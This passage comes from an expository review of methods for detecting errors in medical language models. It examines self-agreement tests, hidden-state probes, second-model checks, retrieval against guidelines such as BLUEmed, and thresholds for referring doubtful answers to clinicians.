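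Two of the tests alter a multiple-choice question, as in the earlier "none of the above" example. Six have the model produce examples or properties of a concept and then judge whether they fit. The other four concern explanations, and one of these, Correct for Incomplete Reason, strongly influenced the clinical result.

In that test, the model must answer a question correctly but leave a key step out of its explanation. A second prompt shows the same model the question and the reply, and asks whether the answer is right but the reasoning incomplete. A "yes" counts as agreement. One question described a 63-year-old man with chronic lung disease who had a fever, a fast heartbeat and worsening breathlessness. GPT-5.1 recommended hospital admission, gave a partial explanation and then judged it incomplete, which counted as agreement. In another trial, GPT-5 diagnosed a bone and cartilage disorder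 in a girl's knee, then answered "no" when asked whether its reasoning was incomplete, which counted as disagreement.

GPT-5's "no" may have been accurate, though. Its explanation covered the girl's age, her injury, the location of the tenderness and the damaged bone under the cartilage, which is a fairly full case for the diagnosis. If a model leaves out nothing important, an accurate answer lowers its score, because nobody checks whether the explanation was incomplete.

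### Mistakes from simulated consultations

The mistakes came from MedMistakes, a dataset described by Proniakin, Fajardo and colleagues (2025) in *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations*. They had one language model play a patient and another play the doctor, then used Gemini 2.5 Flash to score the doctor and extract its mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Flash also turned each mistake into a short patient message designed to provoke it again. The researchers sent these messages to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and kept a mistake if either model repeated it, which left 3,390 of 7,010. Medical experts reviewed 299 of those and confirmed 215, including a few duplicates.

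In one case, a patient with heart disease mentioned chest tightness, poor sleep and restless legs, and asked whether the cause was anxiety. A model replied that the symptoms fitted anxiety, then listed warning signs that would need urgent care. The experts counted this as a mistake because the model should have dealt with the chest tightness first. Many of the other entries are also omissions, such as failing to ask about suicidal thoughts or to warn that taking ibuprofen with certain antidepressants can cause bleeding.

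Mancoridis and Hitzig describe these as "real-world medical errors" in their summary for general readers, but no real patients or doctors took part in the conversations. The experts confirmed that the scenarios and mistakes were valid, and a language model judged whether each tested model had repeated the mistakes. Some of the standards are debatable. When a patient's seizures rose from monthly to once or twice a week, a model advised contacting the neurologist "today or tomorrow", and the experts counted this as a mistake because they held that the patient should make contact the same day.

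### What the regression found

For 49 medical concepts, such as bleeding risk and seizure management, Mancoridis and Hitzig calculated the share of the related mistakes that each model repeated. A mistake that involved three concepts counted as a third of a mistake for each. They had to drop Gemini 3 Pro because it was no longer available, which left nine models and 440 pairs of a model and a concept. They then fitted this equation:

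$$\log\frac{r}{1-r}=\beta_0+\beta_1\times\text{exam accuracy}+\beta_2\times\text{self-agreement}$$

Here $r$ is the expected share of mistakes repeated. Self-agreement is the average of the twelve tests, scaled so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The coefficient $\beta_2$ describes how mistakes change with self-agreement when accuracy on exam questions about the concept stays the same. A positive value means more self-agreement goes with more mistakes.

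The estimated coefficient for self-agreement was 1.116 on the log-odds scale. Self-agreement had a standard deviation of 0.21 across the pairs, and an increase of that size multiplies the odds of repeating a mistake by about 1.26. A model that repeated 70% of the mistakes, which is close to the average, would then repeat about 75%. Models with higher exam accuracy made fewer mistakes.

The 440 pairs are not independent, because each concept appears in about nine of them and each model in about 49. Mancoridis and Hitzig therefore calculated the uncertainty in several ways.

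| Analysis | Coefficient for self-agreement | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowing for repeated concepts | 1.116 | 0.224 | below 0.000001 |
| Allowing for repeated concepts and models | 1.116 | 0.533 | 0.036 |
| Comparing concepts within each model | 0.147 | 0.334 | 0.66 |

The last row gives every model its own baseline, so it compares each model only with itself, and the link almost disappears. Knowing that a model agrees with itself more about seizures than about bleeding risk doesn't help predict which subject it will make more mistakes on.

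This result is limited evidence because the measurements for each pair are noisy. The spread of the scores suggests that each score comes from a single trial of each test, and half of the pairs are based on fewer than two mistakes. The 95% interval for the coefficient runs from about −0.5 to 0.8, so a modest positive or negative link is still possible.

The models also never judged the mistaken advice. Mancoridis and Hitzig measured self-agreement on one set of questions and mistakes on another, so the study doesn't measure error detection and has no catch rate or AUROC. A hospital can conclude that high self-agreement doesn't guarantee safer advice, but it can't use the result to identify wrong answers or assume that making a model less consistent would make it safer.

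### Other explanations for the link

The comparison covers only nine models. With so few, standard errors that account for the same model appearing more than once tend to be too small, and a common correction raises the p-value from 0.036 to about 0.07. The result also depends heavily on the incomplete-explanation test. Without it, the coefficient falls to 0.617 and the p-value rises to 0.236. Mancoridis and Hitzig reran the analysis without each test in turn, but they don't report doing the same for each model, which would show whether one or two models account for the link.

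Gemini 2.5 Pro is an obvious model to leave out. The dataset contains only mistakes that it or GPT-5 had already repeated, and Proniakin and colleagues think this may explain why it handled just 20% of the cases correctly. It also agreed with itself on more than 90% of trials in two of the explanation tests. Its low score may therefore have strengthened the link, even though that score may partly reflect how the researchers chose the cases. But GPT-5 faced the same disadvantage and still had the second-best result, at 44%.

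A tendency to answer "yes" could also affect the scores. In ten of the twelve tests, a model gains a point by answering yes to a question about its own output, even when the question is whether an example is invalid. A model with this tendency might also agree with a patient who suggests that chest tightness is only anxiety. This would produce a link between self-agreement and mistakes without either causing the other. Nobody has tested this explanation, and Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they can't fully separate self-agreement from a tendency to answer yes.

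The link between self-agreement and fewer clinical mistakes could come from differences between models in how readily they say yes, even if models don't generally favor yes. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the models it covered tended to answer "no", whether that meant agreeing or disagreeing. On the incomplete-explanation test, the ten models said yes in only 46% of trials on average. Researchers could check whether these differences explain the link by rewriting half the tests so that "no" is the consistent answer.

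Differences between model generations may matter even more. GPT-4o, from 2024, handled 15% of the MedMistakes cases correctly, and GPT-5.2, from late 2025, handled 53%. When asked to give a right answer for a wrong reason and then judge the result, GPT-4o agreed with itself every time and GPT-5 did so in 47% of trials. If newer models happen to judge more strictly and also write more thorough advice, the regression would link self-agreement with mistakes. Controlling for exam accuracy probably doesn't remove this effect, because accuracy averaged 90% and exam questions don't test whether a model gives safety warnings.

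Mistral Large doesn't fit the pattern well. It had the worst result on the mistakes, handling 13% correctly, but when it produced an invalid example of a concept, it later classified that example as invalid in only 28% of trials.

### Comparisons based on repeated questions

Studies that ask the same question again give mixed results. On the Chinese nursing exam, the systems that repeated their answers more often were also more accurate. Xu and colleagues asked all 237 questions twice. DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.0 Pro repeated 87% and 85% of their answers, and about 93% of each system's repeated answers were right. Sider Fusion and GPT-4o repeated only about 70% of their answers, and 75% and 86% of those were right, respectively.

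Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, found a similar pattern when they compared models of different sizes. They asked each question ten times and called an answer consistent if it appeared at least nine times. On a general-knowledge test at a low temperature, three medium-sized models were consistent on 96% to 99% of questions, and they were more accurate than the small models. Among models of similar size, consistency was a poor guide:

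| Model | Questions answered consistently | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 53% | 59.0% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 74% | 48.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 96% | 82.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 99% | 70.0% |

In each size group, the more consistent model was less accurate by more than 10 points. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports a similar split for reworded questions, with consistency and accuracy correlated at 0.79 among larger models and −0.51 among smaller ones.

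Repeatability can also be so high that it hardly distinguishes between models. In *Comparative Performance of Large Language Models on European Gastroenterology Board-Style Questions*, DeepSeek-R1 and ChatGPT-4o each gave the same answer in all five attempts on 94.6% of questions, but on questions about clinical examination, ChatGPT-4o got 75.4% right and DeepSeek-R1 got 53.8%.

How often a model agrees with itself on average is a poor guide to its accuracy, although its agreement on a particular question may still be informative. Ding found that answers a model repeated more often were more likely to be right in all twelve combinations of model, prompt and test, with correlations of 0.20 to 0.59. On 48 science questions, however, GPT-4.1 reached at least 80% agreement on 81% of them and GPT-4.1 mini did so on 63%, yet both got 48% right. A hospital could use agreement as a weak signal of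 whether an individual answer is right, but not as a reason to prefer the model that agrees with itself more.

### Stable answers and the reasons given for them

A model might also repeat an answer because it relies on the same shortcut each time. Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, compare this to a medical student who has memorised that elderly patients with sudden confusion usually have delirium. The student would give the same answer every time and often be right, but would miss a case where a detail on the heart tracing pointed to something else.

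Bolla and colleagues gave six models 150 US licensing questions and asked each question ten times at a temperature of 0.7. The models also had to name the clinical concepts behind their answers. In a separate test, the researchers removed the cited concepts from the question one at a time and asked again. If the answer changed, they counted the removed concept as one the answer depended on.

One question described a newborn with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single large vessel leaving the heart. GPT-4o-mini chose low parathyroid hormone as the likely finding and cited five concepts. Removing the facial features didn't change its answer, but removing the heart defect did. Three of the five removals changed the answer, for a score of 0.60.

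Across all the models and questions, the average score was only 0.233. Answers that the models repeated more often tended to score lower (correlation −0.466). Bolla and colleagues conclude that a model that always gives the same answer may have "a stable shortcut rather than stable reasoning".

That is possible, but chance could produce much of the correlation. Suppose a model answers A in 70% of runs and B in 30%. Two runs of the unchanged question would give different answers 42% of the time, so removing an irrelevant word would often appear to change the answer. A model that always answers A would never show this effect. Even at a temperature of zero, a small change in wording is more likely to change the answer when the model gives two answers similar probabilities. Bolla and colleagues describe no control for this, such as asking the unchanged question again or removing an irrelevant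 detail.

The newborn case shows why a control is needed. One of the three concepts whose removal changed the answer was DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder that doesn't appear in the case as printed in the paper. If there was nothing to remove, the answer must have changed for another reason.

A low score doesn't necessarily indicate a shortcut either. Exam cases often contain several clues to the same diagnosis, so a doctor who reasoned well could give the same answer with one clue missing. This could also help explain why right answers scored lower than wrong ones (0.212 versus 0.398). A better test would change the decisive clue to point to a different diagnosis, then check whether the model still gave its usual answer.

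Bolla and colleagues also compared the concepts that different models cited as reasons for their answers. Pairs of models chose the same answer 81.2% of the time, but the overlap between their cited concepts was only 8.8%. The overlap is the number of shared concepts divided by the number of distinct concepts that either model cited. If two models each cite five concepts and share one, the overlap is 1/9, or about 11%. MiniMax-M2.5 and MedGemma agreed on 94% of answers with an overlap of 9%.

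Two models can therefore choose the same answer and give different reasons, which matters to anyone who uses a second model as a check. But the concepts overlapped just as little when one model answered the same question repeatedly, from about 3% for GLM-4.7 to 14% for GPT-4o-mini. The explanations stayed fairly similar in meaning from run to run, so much of the difference may come from how the models label the same idea. "Cardiac anomalies" and "congenital heart defect", for example, could count as two concepts. Clinicians would have to match the concepts by meaning to find out how often models that agree have reasoned differently.

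## Hidden states, second models and documents as sources of error signals

When a model gives the same wrong answer every time, its internal activity may still contain signs of the error, or the answer may conflict with a second model's answer or a published guideline. Researchers have used all three sources to catch errors that repeated questioning misses. Most of these successes depend on something the model didn't have when it answered, such as labeled examples, a stronger model or a current document, so they don't show that the model could have caught the error alone.

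### What a probe reads

As a language model processes text, each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, has 28 layers and 3,584 numbers in each list, according to *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026). A probe is a small classifier that takes one of these lists and predicts whether the model's answer is right. The simplest kind multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

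$$P(\text{right})=\sigma(w\cdot h+b)$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state, $w$ holds the weights, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ converts the total into a probability. Researchers fit the weights on questions whose answers they have already marked right or wrong. After that, the probe needs no answer key and almost no extra computing time. But it needs access to the hidden states, so it doesn't work on commercial systems that return only text.

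Tan and colleagues used a slightly larger probe, a three-layer network that takes the hidden state at the last token of the answer. They tested it on four models with 7 billion to 14 billion parameters, using science and trivia questions. Sometimes the probe's training questions came from the same dataset as the test questions, and sometimes from the other one. These are the average AUROCs over the four models and two datasets:

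| Method | Reproducible errors | Arbitrary errors |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Probe, same dataset | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Probe, other dataset | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Probe plus a second model, same dataset | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Probe plus a second model, other dataset | 0.83 | 0.92 |

Reproducible errors were harder for the probe to detect too, but its scores stayed well above chance, even on a dataset it wasn't trained on. It also did better than the model's own verdict. This suggests that the hidden states carry some information about these errors that neither the answer nor the verdict reveals. In *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025) also conclude that models encode information about whether their outputs are true, but they found that a probe trained on one task works on another only if the two need similar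 skills.

This doesn't necessarily mean that the model has recognised its mistake. The probe may partly measure how hard the question is, and Tan and colleagues don't report a question-only baseline that would rule this out. The information may also be available to other models. When a Llama model with 3 billion parameters processed Qwen2.5-7B's answers to science questions, a probe on the Llama model's hidden states scored 0.813 on reproducible errors, compared with 0.825 for a probe on Qwen2.5-7B's own hidden states.

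Stricter comparisons shrink the advantage further. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared hidden states with simple features of the prompt, including the question's category, which served as a guide to difficulty. Hidden states raised prediction accuracy by only 2.4 percentage points overall and lowered it by 2.5 points on obscure subjects. The paper points out that a model's hidden states must encode its decision to refuse, but need not represent whether an answer is correct, because that depends on the world.

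*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports a more favourable result for answers in progress. It tested whether hidden states could predict the correctness of answers that had not yet stated a conclusion after 48 tokens. Hidden states had an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.641 for a classifier that counted the words written so far. Language models trained to judge the same text did better than the word-counting classifier, and hidden states did not beat every such model across different questions. Hidden states still carried a signal when two answers to the same question were compared, where the question's difficulty can't help predict which answer is correct.

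When a probe flags an error, the information comes from the model, but a separate classifier makes the judgment after being trained on answers that people marked. The model still gives the wrong answer. This is better described as using an outside instrument than as the model detecting its own error.

### Probes on medical questions

The most convincing medical result comes from Alkiek, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *HARISSA*, a system for running small models on local hardware. They trained probes on Qwen 3.5 4B's own answers to MedQA questions and compared what a classifier could predict at different stages:

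| Information available | AUROC on MedQA |
|---|---|
| The question text alone | 0.53 |
| Hidden state before the model answers | 0.63 |
| Hidden state after the model answers | 0.83 |

Question difficulty explains little of the last figure, because most of the signal appears only after the model has written an answer. By contrast, the question text alone gave 0.74 on a set of general reasoning problems.

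The AUROC of 0.83 also depends on extra training that Alkiek and colleagues gave the model itself, using marked answers, to make its hidden states indicate correctness more clearly. Without this training, the AUROC was 0.12 lower, at about 0.71. The training changed the model's accuracy by less than two points, so it made errors easier to detect without removing many of them. The study doesn't separate reproducible errors from arbitrary ones, and Tan and colleagues' results suggest that the AUROC would be lower for reproducible errors.

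Pooling results across datasets can make an error detector look much better than it is. In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) trained probes on four models' answers to medical questions and reported AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.86. The questions came from four datasets with very different error rates. Meditron-7B, for example, got 74% of the MedQA questions wrong but only 5% of a set of automatically generated research questions. A detector could use that difference to predict errors by recognising only which dataset a question came from. The paper gives enough counts to calculate how well such a detector would do.

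| Model | Probe, all datasets pooled | Knowing only the dataset | Probe, MedQA alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMC-LLaMA-7B | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Meditron-7B | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| BioMistral-7B | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.79 |

For PMC-LLaMA and Meditron, nearly all of the pooled score could come from the probe distinguishing the datasets. Llama 3.1 8B, the only general-purpose model of the four, is the exception. Its probe worked within MedQA, and a probe trained on MedMCQA, the Indian entrance-exam questions, scored 0.76 on MedQA. The same transfer gave 0.49 to 0.61 for the three medical models.

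Vankadaru and colleagues also tried to correct the errors by changing the activity of the neurons most closely linked to them. This did not work significantly better than the control interventions in any of 16 combinations of model and dataset. A probe may therefore predict errors from a signal that the model doesn't use when it answers.

*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto, 2026) controls for question difficulty by pairing each of 500 MedQA questions with both its right answer and one wrong option. A detector that saw only the question would therefore score 0.5, but probes on four small models averaged 0.775. Their scores fell by only about 0.03 on specialties absent from training, and by about 0.10 when the statements were rewritten as clinical notes, patient messages or slang.

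Performance fell far more when the same probes were tested on another exam, MedMCQA, where they scored between 0.52 and 0.60. Rewriting some of the MedMCQA questions in the style of MedQA didn't help, and Mishra and colleagues suspect that the way exam writers construct the wrong options matters. The probes also tended to reject correct statements containing a negation, which would be a serious fault in a clinic, where advice is often about what not to give.

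Exam writers wrote the wrong answers in this study, so the results measure how well a probe recognises false medical statements in general, not the model's own errors specifically. For the two larger models, asking the model whether the statement was correct and using the probability of "yes" as the score worked about as well as the probe, so reading the hidden states added little to the model's stated judgement.

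#### Images

For medical images, *MAGIC* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.89 from a probe on the internal features of two vision-language models, LLaVA-Med-7B and MedGemma 4B. For both models, the AUROC was lowest on VQA-RAD, a set of questions about scans. Any answer with less than a perfect automatic grade counted as an error, so the results mix partly wrong answers with completely wrong ones.

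In *MedProb*, Nourbakhsh, Yang and Rios (2026) used probes to predict the correct option rather than whether the model's answer was correct. On yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions about tissue slides, Gemma 4B chose correctly 57.0% of the time, while a probe on its hidden states, trained on up to 1,000 labelled examples, reached 86.4%. In one case the model correctly described a lobed mass with a bluish tint but wrongly concluded that it was a tumour of cartilage, while the probe correctly answered "no". Nourbakhsh and colleagues conclude that models often represent the correct answer but fail to express it.

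Their own control experiments suggest a more modest conclusion. They retrained the probe for Llama 3.2 11B with a blank picture in place of every image. On VQA-RAD it still got 68.4% right, about the same as the model's normal answers with the real scan (68.1%). With the real scan, the probe reached 76.0%. A trained probe can therefore do quite well by learning which answers are common for which questions, and only the remaining gain of about eight points depends on the image. On the tissue slides, where the gap had been largest, the models' written answers caught up with the probe after the models also trained on that dataset.

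### Adding a second model

Tan and colleagues' cross-model probe works by giving the first model's answer to a second model, called the verifier, and training another probe on the verifier's hidden states. The verifier doesn't write anything. The final score combines the two probes:

$$\text{score}=(1-\lambda)\,s_{\text{first}}+\lambda\,s_{\text{second}}$$

The researchers chose the weight $\lambda$ that worked best on a separate set of questions. On reproducible errors, adding the verifier raised AUROC by 0.01 to 0.08 when the training and test questions came from the same dataset, and by 0.05 to 0.10 when they didn't.

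The weights indicate how much each model contributed to the gains. With a 3-billion-parameter verifier, half or more of the weight stayed on Qwen2.5-7B's own hidden states, and the AUROC rose from 0.825 to at most 0.845. Llama 3.1 70B received 85% of the weight and raised the AUROC to 0.879. With Qwen2.5-72B as the verifier, $\lambda$ was 1, so Qwen2.5-7B's hidden states contributed nothing. In that case, a larger model is assessing a smaller one's answer, and any success comes from an outside check.

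#### How often two models make the same mistake

A second model can help only if it doesn't share the error. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B reproducibly got wrong. That is encouraging, but the criterion is strict. A question wouldn't count if Llama gave the same wrong answer in 14 samples and a different one in the fifteenth. Llama 3.1 70B is also much larger than Qwen2.5-14B, so it should get many of these questions right.

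*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they often give the same answer, and that this happens more among accurate models. A Google model and a model from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

The two findings can both be true because they have different denominators. Suppose one model makes 100 errors, and a second model gets 80 of those questions right and 20 wrong. If the second model gives the same wrong answer on 15 of the 20, the models match on 75% of their joint errors but on only 15% of the first model's errors. The 15% is the relevant figure for a hospital using the second model as a check, because it is the share of errors that comparing the two answers would miss. Multiple-choice questions also raise the match rate, because they leave only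 a few wrong answers to choose from.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the errors that two checkers both miss. If they accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the share of false claims that both accept is

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Two checkers that each accept 10% of false claims would both accept 1% of them if their errors were independent. With a correlation of 0.36, the average that Gorbett and colleagues found for one kind of probe on models from the same family, they would both accept 4.2%. Choosing models from different families lowered the correlation to 0.26, which would reduce the joint rate to 3.3%. If one of the checkers then accepted only 5% of false claims and the correlation stayed the same, the joint rate would fall to 2.2%.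 The second model's accuracy can therefore matter more than whether it comes from a different family.

Their measurements on 15 open models and five non-medical datasets are consistent with this. Pairs of models from different families jointly accepted 8.9% of false claims, compared with 9.8% for pairs from the same family, but with another kind of probe, different-family pairs accepted slightly more. Using probes instead of the models' written verdicts reduced joint acceptance from 13.3% to 9.1%, but only because the probes were more accurate, since their errors were at least as correlated as those of the written verdicts.

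They also describe a way to find some shared errors without an answer key. Both models judge each claim and its opposite, such as "drug A stays in the body longer than drug B" and "drug A stays in the body for less time than drug B". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. This check exposed 30% to 78% of the shared errors in written verdicts. It can't detect cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those verdicts are as consistent as correct ones.

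Little of this evidence concerns medicine, but Alkiek and colleagues ran four sizes of Qwen 3.5 on MedQA. The largest got 88.4% right, and at least one of the four was right on 95.3% of the questions. So a smaller model had the right answer on roughly six in ten of the largest model's errors, though probably sometimes by luck. Choosing the answer with the highest probe score raised accuracy only to 89.7%, so the probes could rarely show which model was right.

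Models' errors may overlap much more on outdated facts. In response to Epstein's vaccine question, 25 of 28 models gave the same superseded rule, so a second model would probably have confirmed it. Models can also give the same answer for different stated reasons, so a matching answer doesn't establish that the second model checked the first one's reasoning.

### Checking against documents

A current guideline can correct an error that every model shares. *BLUEmed* (You, Tran and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks clinical notes against medical reference sites. It targets substitutions, in which the wrong term reads as naturally as the right one and would pass a spell-checker, such as "methotrexate" in place of the diabetes drug metformin.

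The system first turns a note into three to five search queries, each about one diagnosis, drug or procedure. Two copies of a language model then assess the note separately, one with passages from Mayo Clinic's website and the other with passages from WebMD. A copy that suspects an error has to name the wrong term and propose a replacement. If the two disagree, each responds to the other's argument. Another copy, acting as the judge, sees the arguments and retrieved passages but not the note. Finally, fixed rules cancel likely false alarms, for example when neither argument names a specific pair of terms.

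You et al. tested it on 597 notes from the MEDEC benchmark. Experts had planted errors in 311 of them and left the other 286 correct. The model was GPT-4o, with a few marked examples in the prompt. The counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages.

| System | Errors caught, of 311 | Correct notes flagged, of 286 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model with Mayo Clinic passages | 87 (28%) | 31 (11%) | 59% |
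| One model with WebMD passages | 93 (30%) | 27 (9%) | 60% |
| Debate without documents | 249 (80%) | 201 (70%) | 55% |
| BLUEmed | 199 (64%) | 72 (25%) | 69% |

The debate without documents caught the most errors because it flagged three-quarters of all the notes. BLUEmed was clearly better at separating notes with errors from those without, but it is uncertain how much of the improvement came from the documents, because BLUEmed also has rules that cancel false alarms and the paper doesn't test the system without them. Accuracy also varied with the model, at 69.1% with GPT-4o but only 61.5% with the newer GPT-5.2.

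More than half of the test notes contained an error, which is unlikely on a hospital ward. If 50 of 1,000 notes had errors and BLUEmed's detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, it would catch about 32 of them and flag about 239 correct notes, so roughly seven out of eight warnings would be false. You and colleagues describe BLUEmed as a way to select notes for a clinician to review.

#### References and patient records

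A reference site contains general medical facts, so it can't establish what happened to a particular patient. Suppose a note records atrial flutter when the heart tracing showed atrial fibrillation, a different rhythm disorder. Both conditions are real and the same treatment plan might suit either, so everything in the note could be consistent with the Mayo Clinic's page on atrial flutter. Catching the error would require the report of the tracing.

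You et al. mention earlier systems that similarly use a separate model to search clinical summaries for claims that the source doesn't support. This suits model-written summaries because the source is available for comparison. It wouldn't catch a mistake already in the record, and checking against a reference site might not either.

Both kinds of document check are outside checks, even when the model that made the error also does the comparing, because the correct information comes from the document. The model still needs some skill to detect the conflict.

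#### Why planted errors are a different test

BLUEmed's catch rate of 64% is weak evidence that a model can find its own mistakes, because GPT-4o didn't write the notes in MEDEC or choose the errors. An expert who changes one diagnosis in a finished note may leave the symptoms, test results and treatment unchanged, and these can contradict the new diagnosis. When a model makes its own diagnostic error, it usually writes an explanation that fits the error, as in the hospital pneumonia case described earlier.

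A model may also reject a planted error only because it would never have written it. But if GPT-4o had learned a false fact, it might write that fact in a note and then accept it when checking the note. BLUEmed's two assessors and its judge would all be copies of the same model, so they could all accept the false fact, and only the retrieved passages would contradict it.

In a direct test, GPT-4o would write notes from real consultations, and clinicians would mark the errors before BLUEmed checked the notes. Running the check with and without the retrieved passages would separate the errors GPT-4o could find on its own from those it could find only with the passages.

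## Withholding doubtful answers and referring them to a clinician

A hospital has to decide how to use an error score, whether it comes from repeated samples, a probe or a second model. The usual design shows an answer when the estimated chance of error is low, and otherwise withholds it and refers the question to a clinician. The clinician then has to handle the referred cases and also notice any errors in the answers the system showed.

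### The referral threshold

Suppose an answer has a probability $p$ of being wrong. Showing it costs $p$ times the cost of a wrong answer on average, while referring it costs a fixed amount of a clinician's time. Referral is the cheaper choice when

$$p\times C_{\text{error}}>C_{\text{referral}},\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>\frac{C_{\text{referral}}}{C_{\text{error}}}$$

If an error is 20 times as bad as a referral, the hospital should refer every answer with more than a 5% (1 in 20) chance of being wrong. Aperstein, Tzahar and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-pathology Chest X-ray Classification with Rejection Mechanisms*, credit a 1970 paper by C. Chow with formalising this trade-off between errors and referrals.

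In this invented example, a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong. The hospital knows from past cases how often answers with each score are wrong.

| Error score | Answers | Wrong answers | Chance of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 500 | 5 | 1% |
| Low | 250 | 10 | 4% |
| Medium | 150 | 25 | 17% |
| High | 100 | 60 | 60% |

The next table counts an error as 20 units and a referral as 1, and assumes that the clinician always answers correctly.

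| Answers referred | Errors shown | Right answers withheld | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 2,000 |
| High scores | 40 | 40 | 900 |
| Medium and high scores | 15 | 165 | 550 |
| All except very low scores | 5 | 405 | 600 |
| All | 0 | 900 | 1,000 |

The best trade-off between errors and referrals is to refer answers with medium and high scores, the two groups with error rates above 5%. This removes 85 errors, but about two-thirds of the referred answers were right. Referring the next group as well would remove ten more errors and withhold another 240 right answers. If an error were only five times as bad as a referral, the threshold would rise to 20% and the hospital would refer only answers with high scores.

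Real scores usually separate right answers from wrong ones less well than in this example. In the study by Eryılmaz and colleagues, withholding the half of the answers with the most disagreement raised accuracy by only 4 to 10 points, and the entropy filter for radiology questions still let through half of GPT-4.1's errors. If a score carried no information, every answer would have a 10% chance of being wrong, and the rule would refer all 1,000.

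The rule also needs a true probability, and a model's stated confidence is often too high, so the hospital has to replace it with the error rate measured on past answers with similar scores. Even then, the rate describes a group of answers and can't show whether a particular one is wrong. If the score is based on self-agreement, an error the model repeats every time will be among the 500 answers with very low scores, and the hospital would catch it only by referring every answer to a clinician.

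Clinicians make mistakes too. If the clinician would get a proportion $q$ of the referred cases wrong, the rule becomes

$$p>q+\frac{C_{\text{referral}}}{C_{\text{error}}}$$

If the clinician is wrong 8% of the time, the threshold in the example rises from 5% to 13%. The clinician's error rate can matter a great deal for difficult questions. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026) describes a Pakistani trial in which 58 physicians worked through six written cases. Those with a language model averaged 71.4% on a diagnostic reasoning score, compared with 42.6% for those without one. Overall, the model alone did better than physicians using it, though they beat it in about a third of cases. Ideally, a referral policy would send clinicians those cases, which may not be the ones where the model is least certain.

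Asking for more information can take fewer resources than a referral. The same article covers BODHI, a framework that encourages models to ask questions and express doubt. It raised the rate at which one model asked an appropriate clarifying question from less than 8% to 97%. So far its developers have tested it only on written cases. Because the model asks a question almost every time, its questions don't show which answers are doubtful.

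### Chest X-ray classifiers that withhold a finding

Some of the most detailed recent work on withholding concerns chest X-ray classifiers. These models return a probability for each possible finding, such as fluid around the lungs, rather than text, and the system can withhold uncertain findings. *AI Refuses Unclear Chest X-Rays to Cut Errors* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a paper in *Scientific Reports* on one such system. The preprint by Aperstein and colleagues appears to be an earlier version of that paper, since it uses the same neural network, three test datasets and method of withholding findings.

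The system measures uncertainty with the entropy of a yes-or-no prediction:

$$H(p)=-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the finding is present. Entropy is highest at 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. The thresholds in the preprint range from 0.58 to 0.69. These values suggest that entropy was calculated with natural logarithms. If so, a threshold of 0.58 withholds predictions between about 27% and 73%, while 0.69 withholds only those between about 46% and 54%.

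According to Yesil, the system in the journal paper answered 70% of the predictions on a dataset from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and left the other 30% to radiologists. Balanced accuracy, the average of the system's accuracy on findings that are present and on findings that are absent, rose by 7 to 9 percentage points on the answered predictions for all four findings. Balanced error fell by 25% to 36%, which implies a starting balanced accuracy of roughly 72% to 75%. Withholding 30% at random would have left balanced accuracy about the same, so the entropy score identified predictions that were more likely to be wrong.

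The preprint's results are more mixed. It reports AUROC, a measure of how well the classifier separates X-rays with a finding from those without it, before and after the system withholds doubtful predictions. AUROC rose in eight of twelve combinations of dataset and finding and fell in four. The largest drop, from 0.733 to 0.680, was for consolidation (an opaque area of lung) on the NIH data, where the system withheld 43% of predictions. The journal paper reports a different measure and may use a revised method, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

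The amount of work left for radiologists also varied widely. Aperstein and colleagues set their thresholds on separate data, with a default limit of 25% on the share of answers withheld. On the NIH test data, the system withheld 25% to 46%, depending on the finding. On MIMIC-CXR, another large set of chest X-rays, it withheld at most about 3%. A hospital that copied a threshold from elsewhere could therefore face far more referrals than planned, or almost none.

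Withholding can also make the remaining predictions worse. Lopez, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, tested models that identify the medical conditions of intensive-care patients. The models did well on standard measures, but withholding uncertain predictions could substantially lower performance on the rest. The models often assigned high uncertainty to correct predictions and low uncertainty to incorrect ones, particularly for conditions that were rare in the data. Averages over all conditions can hide this problem, so it is worth checking each condition separately before using a threshold to withhold predictions.

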